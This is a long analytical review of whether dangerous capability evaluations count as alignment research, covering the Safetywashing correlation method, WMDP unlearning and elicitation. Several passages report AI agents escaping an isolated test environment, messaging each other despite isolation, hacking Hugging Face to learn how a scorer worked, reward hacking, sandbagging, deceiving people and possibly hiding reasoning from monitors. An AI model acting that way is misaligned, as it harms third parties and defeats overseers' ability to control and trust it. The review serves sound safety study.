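Suppose, however, that a misaligned model would recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever it did. The test would then catch only 30% of misaligned models, and a model that passed would have about a 7.6% chance of being misaligned. To work out how reassuring a pass is, evaluators need to know how well the model can recognise tests, which is a capability.

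Measuring a model's ability to deceive is more closely connected to alignment research than measuring its ability to help with a bioweapon, because it helps researchers decide how much to trust tests for misalignment. On its own, it doesn't show whether the model is misaligned.

### The Hugging Face incident

ExploitGym is an academic hacking benchmark with 898 tasks. The programmer Simon Willison stresses that it tests turning known security flaws into working attacks, a more dangerous skill than finding flaws. OpenAI runs it without the safeguards that restrict hacking in its products to estimate the most its models can do.

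In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model it did not intend to release. Copies of the models, working as agents, escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on July 19 and disclosed the incident publicly two days later.

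*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had at first described the attack as an attempt to get the test solutions. The investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts during six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, which it apparently did not do. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment.

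#### What the benchmarks had indicated

The models' ability to do this should not have been a surprise. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that several independent benchmarks had already shown leading models finding flaws in real software and using them to get into realistic systems. GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over AISI's entire simulated corporate network, a task AISI estimated would take human experts several working days. Epoch AI wrote this the day after OpenAI's disclosure, when the relevant results were easy to pick out, and it concedes that the details would have been hard to predict. But the benchmarks had shown models carrying out the right kind of attack before the incident.

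Epoch AI treats the models' choice to attack as a separate matter. The capability scores had given no indication of it, partly because a model scores zero on an unsolved task whether it gives up or attacks another company. ExploitGym has 198 tasks that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and some are probably impossible. These make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

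#### Where the disposition had shown itself

The evidence of a disposition to cheat had been in the records of what the models did. OpenAI reviewed the models' reasoning during training and found that cheating had increased over the runs that led to the incident. One model, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, found a way to access the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Agents had also begun leaving each other messages in May. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the hacking evaluation, but they decided that it did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

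Other evaluators had seen similar behaviour. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked for cheating in its hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat. When a set-up mistake made one task impossible, a model tried to get into AISI's own test infrastructure from outside. AISI found this by examining what the models had done during capability evaluations. Examining runs in this way can therefore provide evidence about alignment as well as capability.

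AISI also found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and suggests that the details of training matter a good deal. This is some of the best evidence for measuring capability and alignment separately, because a developer could not have predicted a model's rate of cheating from its capability score.

Cheating also makes the scores less trustworthy. Sandbagging makes a model look weaker than it is, and reward hacking can make it look stronger, so a success establishes a minimum level of ability only if the model succeeded in the intended way. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for this reason, and says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests of hacking ability are a partial exception, since breaking into the scoring system demonstrates some of that ability.

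#### OpenAI's lessons for alignment

OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports. The company blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. Its models rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to look for a way around it. To measure the models' maximum ability, OpenAI had given some of them far more computation than its customers get, so the capability evaluation also created good conditions for misbehaviour.

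After the incident, OpenAI wrote a test of how readily a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. That is reassuring about the products, but it also means that propensity depends on the setting as well as the model, so a rate measured in one setting may be badly wrong for another.

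The later version of this test, in the OpenAI system card for Astra, shows that a small change can turn a capability evaluation into an alignment evaluation. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag (the hidden string that proves success) in a part of the test system that the model was not supposed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI reports that Astra also scored higher on the ordinary benchmark, 42.4% to Sol's 30.3%, so the more capable model cheated less on this test.

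Reaching the planted flag took about as much skill as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems. A model too weak to do that would also have scored zero, even if it had tried to cheat. Astra's zero is informative only because its capability score shows it could have attacked the target. Even so, that result is limited evidence, since AISI saw Astra go out of bounds in a different simulation.

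### How far the separation survives

How capable a model is and how aligned it is remain separate questions. Cheating did not increase with capability across the models AISI tested, and between Sol and Astra, the more capable model cheated less.

Capability and alignment raise different questions, but their measurements depend on each other. A capability score is valid only if the model tried and did not cheat, and finding no misbehaviour in an alignment evaluation means little if the model was unable to misbehave or knew it was being tested. Evaluators can mostly ignore this dependence when testing weak models, but not when a model can recognise tests and underperform without being detected.

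If evaluators could prove that a model is unable to cause some harm, they could rule out that harm without knowing anything about the model's alignment. OpenAI's argument about hidden reasoning in Astra has this form. Its tests indicate that Astra cannot hide the reasoning it needs for a task inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI infers that Astra's ability to evade its monitors is mostly limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. If the premise is right, this limit applies whatever Astra's intentions are.

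But OpenAI's evidence for the premise is that it looked for the ability and didn't find it. A model that concealed the ability would produce the same evidence, and the same system card reports that Astra can sandbag undetected when told to. OpenAI's shorter summary, *Safety overview* (2026), is more careful and says only that the company has seen no evidence of such reasoning. A proof of inability can substitute for knowledge of a model's alignment only if evaluators have some other reason to think the inability is real.

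Evaluators can trust the failures of an old model such as GPT-2 because a model that weak could not plan to fool anyone. With a somewhat stronger model, they could first show that it cannot sandbag without getting caught, and then trust its other failures. They seem unable to show this for Astra. The remaining option is to use training to bring out any hidden ability, as Taylor and colleagues recommend, but they tested this on only two sandbagging models in their study's main game, both made from the same older Llama model.

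Removing sandbagging and checking transcripts for cheating are much closer to alignment research than a hacking test is, because both deal with whether a model is trying to do what its evaluators asked. With the strongest models, evaluators need to do this work before they can interpret the hacking score.

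## Testing whether an evaluation tracks safety or general capability

Definitions haven't settled whether dangerous capability evaluations count as alignment research, and neither have the names of the teams that run them. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) complain that people often count research as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it. They propose an empirical check of whether the models that do best on a safety benchmark are simply the models that do best at everything.

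"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" defines safetywashing as presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. It argues that benchmarks should measure differential progress, which is improvement in safety beyond what rising capability brings by itself. If a developer trains a bigger model and its score on a truthfulness test rises by exactly as much as its size would predict, the model may be more truthful, but the developer has made no differential progress.

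### The correlation method

Ren and colleagues first gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They also ran a separate analysis of 27 base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. They rescaled every benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then gave them the weighted sum of the benchmarks along which the models differ most. The capability score of model *i* is

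capability score of *i* = *B*(*i*,1) × *w*(1) + … + *B*(*i*,12) × *w*(12),

where *B*(*i*,*j*) is the model's rescaled score on benchmark *j* and *w*(*j*) is that benchmark's weight. This one number captured 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models.

The second step takes a safety benchmark, scores it so that higher always means safer, and calculates

capability correlation = corr(capability score, safety score)

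across the models. Ren and colleagues use Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the models. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so a safety benchmark with a correlation that high is about as close to general capability as an ordinary capability benchmark is. Ren and colleagues call anything below 0.40 low.

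Five hypothetical models each take an ethics quiz and a test of how often they resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training.

| Model | Capability score | Ethics quiz | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 41% | 60% |
| B | −2 | 55% | 35% |
| C | 0 | 52% | 72% |
| D | 2 | 70% | 48% |
| E | 4 | 83% | 66% |

When there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. For five models, the denominator is 120. The models rank in the same order on the quiz as on the capability score, except that B and C swap places, so *S* = 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On jailbreaks, models A to E rank 3rd, 1st, 5th, 2nd and 4th from the bottom, so *S* = 4 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 14 and the correlation is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3.

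A developer could expect to raise its quiz score just by building a more capable model, so a higher score would be poor evidence of special effort on safety. Resistance to jailbreaks seems to depend mostly on something other than capability, and it would be worth finding out what the developer of model C did. The low correlation with capability doesn't show that the jailbreak test is good, though, since a benchmark that produced random numbers would also tend to have a low correlation.

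Five models are also far too few for a real study. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark on which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Across the first nine models, the share of harmless records a model correctly identified correlated at 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge. With twenty models, the correlation was 0.16.

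### What Ren and colleagues found

Around half of the safety benchmarks turned out to track general capability closely. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capability correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.787 |
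| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists them | −0.314 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP, chemistry | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.811 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.860 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.875 |

More capable models knew more about ethics but were also more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to measure capability, while tests of propensity may not. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each test's correlation with capability.

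How a test is scored can affect its correlation with general capability as much as what it tests. Two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy correlate with accuracy at 0.955 and 0.201. The first correlation is higher because that measure also rewards correct answers. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues scored their twenty models on recognising unsafe records as well as harmless ones, the correlation with MMLU rose from 0.16 to 0.71.

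The MT-Bench result does not easily support the strong conclusion Ren and colleagues draw from it, that much of what people call alignment is capability under another name. MT-Bench consists of 80 conversational questions, and a model that deceived its developers once in a million conversations could get an excellent score. Ren and colleagues concede that current benchmarks miss such cases if they exist. The high correlation with capability may therefore reflect a fault in the benchmark rather than a fact about alignment.

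### Later studies

The 2024 result has held up fairly well. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks. The benchmarks meant to measure ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. The overall findings were similar for models released before and after October 2024. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks often resembled each other because they shared a format, such as having a language model grade the answers, even when they were meant to measure different things.

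Other benchmarks clearly measure something other than capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models state falsehoods under pressure, and measures their factual accuracy separately. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.873 with accuracy and −0.599 with honesty.

A benchmark that is independent of capability doesn't necessarily measure safety in general. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks, run on 134 models, measured three different abilities. One was roughly strictness in refusing requests. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of whether they answer harmless ones. A developer could raise its model's scores on some of these benchmarks by making it refuse more requests, harmful or not, which would look like differential progress under the correlation test.

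### Applying the method to dangerous capabilities

WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test, has some of the most negative correlations in the study. They are negative because Ren and colleagues count correct answers about hazardous subjects against the model. A hacking test with the same scores as the invented ethics quiz would have a correlation of −0.9.

Ren and colleagues conclude that tests of this kind are not prone to safetywashing. They are right that a developer can't train a bigger model and advertise its WMDP score as a safety improvement, because the score usually gets worse. But Desai and colleagues judge which concept a benchmark measures by the size of its correlations, ignoring the sign. By that standard, WMDP is about as close to general capability as QuALITY, a reading test that Ren and colleagues call redundant. WMDP's correlation with general capability is −0.875 for biology,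 and QuALITY's is 0.888. Squaring the WMDP figure suggests that the capability ranking accounts for about 77% of the variation in the hazard ranking.

A strong correlation with general capability shows that dangerous capability evaluations measure risk rather than safety. We would expect this correlation from a valid test if more capable models really are more dangerous in the wrong hands. It doesn't make the evaluations capability research, because measuring a model doesn't change it.

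Ren and colleagues note that benchmarks give developers something to compete on and provide diagnostic information that can guide policy. A close link to capability is a serious problem for the first purpose if the benchmark is supposed to reward safety, but much less of a problem for the second. A regulator usually wants to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a rank correlation can't show that. All five invented models could be above the threshold, or all below it, with the same correlation.

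Comparing different models' scores on a dangerous capability evaluation can't by itself show differential progress, because the model with the lower hazard score may just be less capable overall. The evaluation can help show such progress if researchers test one model before and after adding a safeguard and check that it has kept its general abilities.

### WMDP as a measure and a target

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a test intended for this kind of comparison as well as for measuring hazards. The test, whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to develop. Specialists started from threat models and wrote questions about knowledge close to the most dangerous kind, then removed anything they considered sensitive.

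Li and colleagues kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions private. A model scored similarly on these and on the public biology questions, so the public ones seem to be a reasonable proxy for more hazardous knowledge. They are a weaker proxy for the ability to make a weapon because, as the researchers point out, a model with a high score may be unable to combine what it knows into a workable series of steps.

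#### Removing the knowledge

Taking knowledge out of a trained model is called unlearning. Li and colleagues' method, RMU, continues the model's training on two collections of text, one about hazardous subjects and one of ordinary encyclopedia articles. The training minimises

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss.

The forget loss falls as the model's internal activity on hazardous text approaches a fixed random pattern, which later parts of the model can't use. The retain loss is low as long as the model's activity on ordinary text stays close to the original model's, and α sets the balance between the two losses. The method doesn't train on the test questions, but the hazardous biology text consisted of papers that the specialists used to write those questions.

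Li and colleagues then measured accuracy on both WMDP and MMLU. RMU succeeds if WMDP accuracy falls towards the 25% expected from guessing while MMLU accuracy stays up. For Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. RMU therefore removed about 84% of the model's above-chance score in biology and about 3% of its above-chance score on MMLU. This looks like a clear case of differential progress, even though ranking different models by their WMDP scores does not show it.

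The removal was not very precise, and the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. Li and colleagues didn't try the method on chemistry because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

#### Whether the knowledge was really gone

Li and colleagues' own checks were encouraging. Probes trained on the model's internal activity could answer the questions only slightly better than chance. An automated jailbreak got answers from an ordinary model in under 50 steps but only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. The jailbreak test used just one question from each of two subjects. Because RMU changes only three layers of the model, Li and colleagues acknowledged that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They also excluded further training by an attacker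 from their threat model, reasoning that a company that keeps its model's weights private can apply unlearning as the last step before release.

Later researchers found that further training was the main weakness. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews tests of safeguards that developers add to open models after their main training, and reports that attackers can consistently undo them within several hundred training steps. The researchers, from AISI and the research group EleutherAI, instead trained models from scratch on data from which they had tried to remove hazardous biology. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of related text. However, they could still use hazardous information in the prompt, and no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined supplying such information with further training.

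In a model that nobody has modified, a low WMDP score probably means that the model never learned the material, but after unlearning it may mean that the knowledge is still there and easy to recover, like a hidden skill in a sandbagging model. An evaluator would have to try retraining the model before trusting the score, at least if attackers could do the same. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) still uses the original pair of scores, accuracy on WMDP and MMLU, to judge a newer unlearning method.

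#### Does the target make the test safety research?

Li and colleagues argue that the lack of a public benchmark was holding back research on unlearning. If so, writing their benchmark, WMDP, contributed to safety in a way that writing a private hacking test does not. Then an evaluation arguably becomes safety research once someone uses it to develop a mitigation.

The problem with this rule is that an evaluation's status depends on what other people do later. A hacking test could become safety research years after it was written, even if none of its tasks had changed. It seems better to count the mitigation as safety research and the test as a tool it needs. A project that builds both, as Li and colleagues' did, is then safety research as a whole.

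Unlearning isn't alignment research in the narrow sense, because a model that has lost its knowledge of virology tries to do the same things as before and is worse at some of them. An undated post, *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, lists unlearning as alignment work, but it defines alignment broadly enough to include making AI systems safe and reliable.

### What a correlation cannot decide

Ren and colleagues want to define AI safety as a set of research goals that are empirically separable from general capability. But a metric's correlation with general capability depends on which models are tested, and that group can change. If every developer removed knowledge of hazardous biology from its most capable models, WMDP's correlation would move towards zero even though its questions had stayed the same. Ren and colleagues accept this and recommend checking the correlations again as new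 training methods spread.

A correlation also can't show the effects of the research. One group could write 200 hacking tasks, give the scores to a government and keep the tasks private. Another could write the same 200 tasks and publish them with an automatic scorer, and developers could then use them for training. Both sets would have the same correlation with general capability when first run, but only the second group would have helped make the next models better at hacking.

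## Whether eliciting capabilities also advances them

Evaluators have to elicit the best performance they can from the models they test, even if they keep their hacking tasks private. A company building a product from the same models would use much the same methods, so elicitation looks like capability research, whatever the evaluators want the results for.

### How evaluators elicit a capability

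METR (2024) carried out most of the steps in an experiment on GPT-4, using 195 fairly easy agent tasks. In one group of tasks, the agent had to try out a simple web game and write a working copy of it.

Evaluators start with the prompt. METR's simplest agent received a short text explaining its situation and how to format its actions. It had only two tools, one for running system commands and one for running Python programs. METR later added tools for editing files, browsing the web and looking at images. The scaffold runs each command the model writes, returns the output and prompts the model for its next action, until the model submits an answer.

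Evaluators can also use more computation on each task. METR's most elaborate agent proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, chose among them. The last method is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on selected examples and so changes its weights. METR fine-tuned only the model that chose among actions, and it had to use OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so a team with full access to the weights might have achieved more.

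*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares such methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to increase to improve performance as much as the method does. A scaffold that helps as much as doubling the training computation has a gain of 2. This scale makes the worry about elicitation easy to see, because a good scaffold can substitute for a bigger model.

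Evaluators have to do this elicitation work because the people they worry about will do it too. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SWE-bench Lite, a test in which models fix real faults in open-source software. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the problems with an early scaffold that looked up relevant text, and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. OpenAI concluded that risk assessments must allow for improvements that other people make. But these were the worst and best scaffolds on a public leaderboard, so a careful evaluator's error would probably be smaller than the gap between them.

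Prompts and scaffolds may also fail to reveal an ability that a model is hiding. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper from the 2025 machine learning conference ICML, describes models that researchers trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. On multiple-choice questions, better prompting recovered the ability, even from models built with a new, more robust method of hiding. Activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the more robust models. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it, and found signs that combining methods helps.

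Developers also use fine-tuning to turn a raw model into a product. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes that whole phase of development as elicitation. It cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that most of the improvements in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training. Evaluators therefore can't be distinguished from developers by their techniques. They might be distinguished by how much their work adds to what developers already know, and by who gets to use it.

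### The elicitation dilemma

A critic of METR argues that this overlap creates a dilemma. Evaluators either fail to bring out the capabilities that matter and give people false confidence, or they succeed and are then doing public work on making models stronger. The critic also worries more broadly about an "overhang" of abilities that existing models have but nobody has yet drawn out. By the time a test shows that a model has crossed a red line, its untapped abilities may be far past that line.

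Evaluators could also elicit capabilities well and publish only the score, an option the dilemma leaves out. Developers would then learn little about how to improve their models. But outsiders couldn't check whether the elicitation was any good, which would make it harder to answer the charge that evaluations give false confidence.

#### Do evaluators miss capabilities?

Academic evaluations often understate what the best AI models can do. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The typical paper used a model well behind the best one available at the time. The gap was about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on a general capability index. Only about a fifth of the papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on, and roughly half of all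 abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The gap was only a third as large among the 746 papers that gave the date of their tests. Researchers careful enough to report the date may also have used newer models, or the audit may have estimated the other papers' test dates badly. Most of these papers do not test dangerous capabilities, but a policymaker could easily take false comfort from them.

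Specialist evaluators do better, at least on software. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's simple scaffold with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. It compares them on time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how often each product came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, nearly a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat it in only 14.5%. These results conflict with the argument in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* that METR's scaffold is almost certainly worse than both products and that METR's results therefore miss much of the practical progress.

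METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, and its time horizon barely changed. One likely reason the products did poorly is that they are designed for a person to check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, even though there was no user to respond. METR acknowledges that its adaptations of both products were rough, and that a version of GPT-5 specialized for Codex might have done better, though probably not by more than a factor of two.

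This result may not carry over to other kinds of work. Developers have trained their models heavily on coding, so little unused ability may remain there, but models may have much more unused ability on messy tasks that no program can score. One suggestion is to assume that a model could do as well on messy tasks as it does on coding, and to treat the difference between its performance on the two as the elicitation gap. That seems sensible for known methods, but it can't account for methods that nobody has invented yet. An evaluator who used this rule in 2023 could not have known how much models would gain from being trained to reason at length before answering.

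With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had a problem that better elicitation could not solve. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR regarded none of these figures as robust. It still concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI rather than on these figures. That conclusion is less reassuring because it depended partly on the developer's own results.

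#### Do evaluators make models stronger?

METR's experiment on GPT-4 shows how much the developer and the evaluators each contributed to agent performance. OpenAI's post-training raised the simplest agent's success rate by 26 percentage points, from about 5% to 30%. That was comparable to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR's work on prompts, tools and extra computation then added 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

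METR's defenders have answered the dilemma by citing these results, in which OpenAI's efforts contributed far more than METR's, and METR gained little compared with what it could have gained by waiting six months for developers to train their models better. The results are less decisive than this suggests. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, which may exaggerate OpenAI's share. The tasks were also not especially dangerous, and developers may have left more room for improvement on dangerous ones.

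The small gain might mean that METR wasn't very good at elicitation, which would help it against one half of the dilemma and hurt it against the other. But its simplest agent did noticeably better than two public alternatives running the same model. The comparison with Claude Code and Codex suggests that commercial teams, with far more reason to improve their scaffolds, also gained little on this kind of task. A bad set-up can waste most of a model's ability, as GPT-4's 2.7% shows, but improving a decent one seems to bring much smaller gains.

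Elicitation is capability research, then, when it gives other people a useful method that they would not soon have had anyway. Publishing the scaffolds that took GPT-4 from 2.7% to 28.3% counts as capability research by this standard, even if OpenAI also learned something about risk from the results. METR's elicitation, which added 8 points, mostly does not. Working out how to make a model a much better laboratory assistant for amateur virologists might count, because developers have put less commercial effort into that than into coding. That neglect makes such an evaluation valuable, but it also makes publishing the elicitation method more likely to teach people something new.

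### The overhang argument

Speeding up agents a little might not be harmful. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) used the idea of an overhang to argue against people who wanted evaluators to keep quiet. Suppose companies spend billions on bigger language models but only millions on the agents built from them. Once agents start to look profitable, investment will rise sharply and the easy improvements will arrive all at once. If people make some of those improvements earlier, fewer will be left by then, and later progress will be slower.

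Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back about half a day later, and regarded anything from 0 to 0.9 days as reasonable. A day later on is also worth more than a day now. Researchers will then be able to study systems much closer to the dangerous ones, and governments respond mostly to what AI can already do. Christiano put a later day at about twice the value of a present one, and in many cases much more. Taking one day now as the unit,

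net value = (days returned later × value of a later day) − 1.

The sum is positive when the days returned exceed 1 divided by the value of a later day.

| Days returned later | Net value if a later day is worth 1 day now | If it is worth 2 | If it is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano's two central guesses imply that speeding up agents has a net effect of exactly zero. That fits his ambivalence about whether to speed agents up or slow them down, leaving aside any advantage they have for safety. The case for acceleration depends on a later day being worth well over two present ones, which Christiano thought likely for policy work. He still strongly discourages anyone from speeding up agents to improve safety. His case for sharing information about capabilities relies more on a separate estimate that the benefits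 of sharing are several times larger than the harm from acceleration.

One objection is that early success with agents may attract money and people who then speed up everything else, in which case no time is returned. Christiano had heard this argument and thought the previous ten years of AI suggested otherwise, but conceded that the question was not straightforward. If everyone sped up every kind of progress by a day, powerful AI would arrive a day sooner, so the average number of days returned across all kinds of progress must be zero. The number is positive for neglected areas and negative for crowded ones.

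By this reasoning, the tradeoff looks worse for agents in 2026 than it did in 2023. Agents are no longer neglected, since the large developers sell them and tune them to their own models. The later period in the argument is also much closer. If a day in the near future is worth only 1.2 days now, each day of acceleration has to give back more than 0.83 days to break even, which is unlikely in a crowded field. But the amount at stake has probably shrunk. An evaluator's new scaffold matters less when thousands of engineers are working on the same problem, and if it speeds up progress by an hour instead of a day, every number in the table shrinks by a factor of 24.

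### Whether agents turned out to be safer

All progress counts as equally dangerous in the sum, but Christiano thought that agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. An agent of the 2023 kind works in steps that people can read, and at each step the model does roughly what it expects a person would approve of. Nobody has to turn the goal into a measurable score that the model could game. Such an agent can also reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, and Christiano considered weaker models less likely to be secretly deceptive. He suggested in the essay that agents might become as useful as humans "before we start seeing any serious form of reward hacking".

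That forecast failed, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects many cases of reward hacking. In a 2025 METR test, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original instructions and still 70% when the model was told in the prompt not to do it. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents must recreate a program without seeing its code. Rates vary widely between sets of tasks. Five leading models cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs in AISI's hacking tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

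Developers later trained agents by reinforcement learning on whole tasks, rather than building them from steps that people had approved. They reward the model when, for example, its code passes a set of tests. Passing tests is the kind of measurable goal that Christiano hoped agents could do without, and Rogero explains that training strengthens any cheating that earns the reward. METR's 2024 agent, which chose actions by human ratings, was much closer to what Christiano had in mind, so the idea that steps rated by humans are safer may still be right. But anyone who hastened the arrival of agents in 2023 also hastened the kind that developers later built, so hastening them deserves little extra credit for safety.

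The readable reasoning steps have lasted better. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete them, or to appear to have done so. But the most advanced models still relied on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks, so METR thought monitoring this reasoning was likely to work. It also found Sol's overt misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it.

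This advantage depends on how developers train their models. Rogero warns that penalising models for suspicious reasoning can teach them to hide it while they continue to cheat. In the podcast episode *The most important graph in AI right now*, Barnes agreed with the interviewer that a model rewarded only for right answers might come to reason in ways that people can't follow.

### A grant for a benchmark

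In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, defun (July 2024) objected to two grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended from a programme for testing agents on realistic tasks. The larger, $1,045,620, went to Princeton University for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, whose stated goal was to build intelligent agents. The other, $547,452, went to Carnegie Mellon University for a benchmark of web-based tasks done by software engineers, managers and accountants. Its leader, Graham Neubig, had co-founded All Hands AI, the company behind the open-source coding agent OpenDevin.

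The second grant was for the benchmark, though people have described it as support for OpenDevin, which defun connects to the grant through Neubig. The worry is still reasonable, because a research group needs a good agent to show what current models can do on its benchmark, and a group that already builds one has a strong incentive to improve it with the same staff.

Open Philanthropy had answered this concern in the webinar announcing the programme, and it also ran a survey on the programme's acceleration risks. In the webinar, Max Nadeau, speaking for the funder, accepted that people who build a benchmark will put some effort into a capable agent, but expected them to spend "the majority of the effort" on measurement. He thereby conceded the point about classification, because he treated some capability research as something measurement requires. If a tenth of the Carnegie Mellon grant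 had gone into the agent, that would be about $55,000, a small sum for a company that was building the agent anyway.

A commenter on defun's post thought the phrase "advancing capabilities" was too crude to settle the matter, since some capability work might be among the best things people could do and some among the worst. The commenter noted that a grant could subsidise harmful work but might also draw a researcher's attention away from it, and that funders can judge a finished benchmark more easily than most research. The commenter was mildly sceptical of the grants because many projects like these produce disappointing benchmarks. It seems right to focus on whether the benchmark was worth having, which matters more than the share of the money spent on the agent.

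### How METR handles the risks of its own work

METR has had to make the same judgement about its own work. In August 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center, it explained in ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* why it had cut complete transcripts and the more detailed accounts of what its agents did well and badly from a report on autonomous agents. The team already knew that its evaluations could encourage people to build agents, because the creator of Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, had told it that a description of them in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 was an inspiration. The team thought that someone would soon have built such an agent anyway, and noted that LangChain, another tool for building agents, was developed earlier and independently. Holding back transcripts would not have prevented the inspiration, since it came from a description of the tests.

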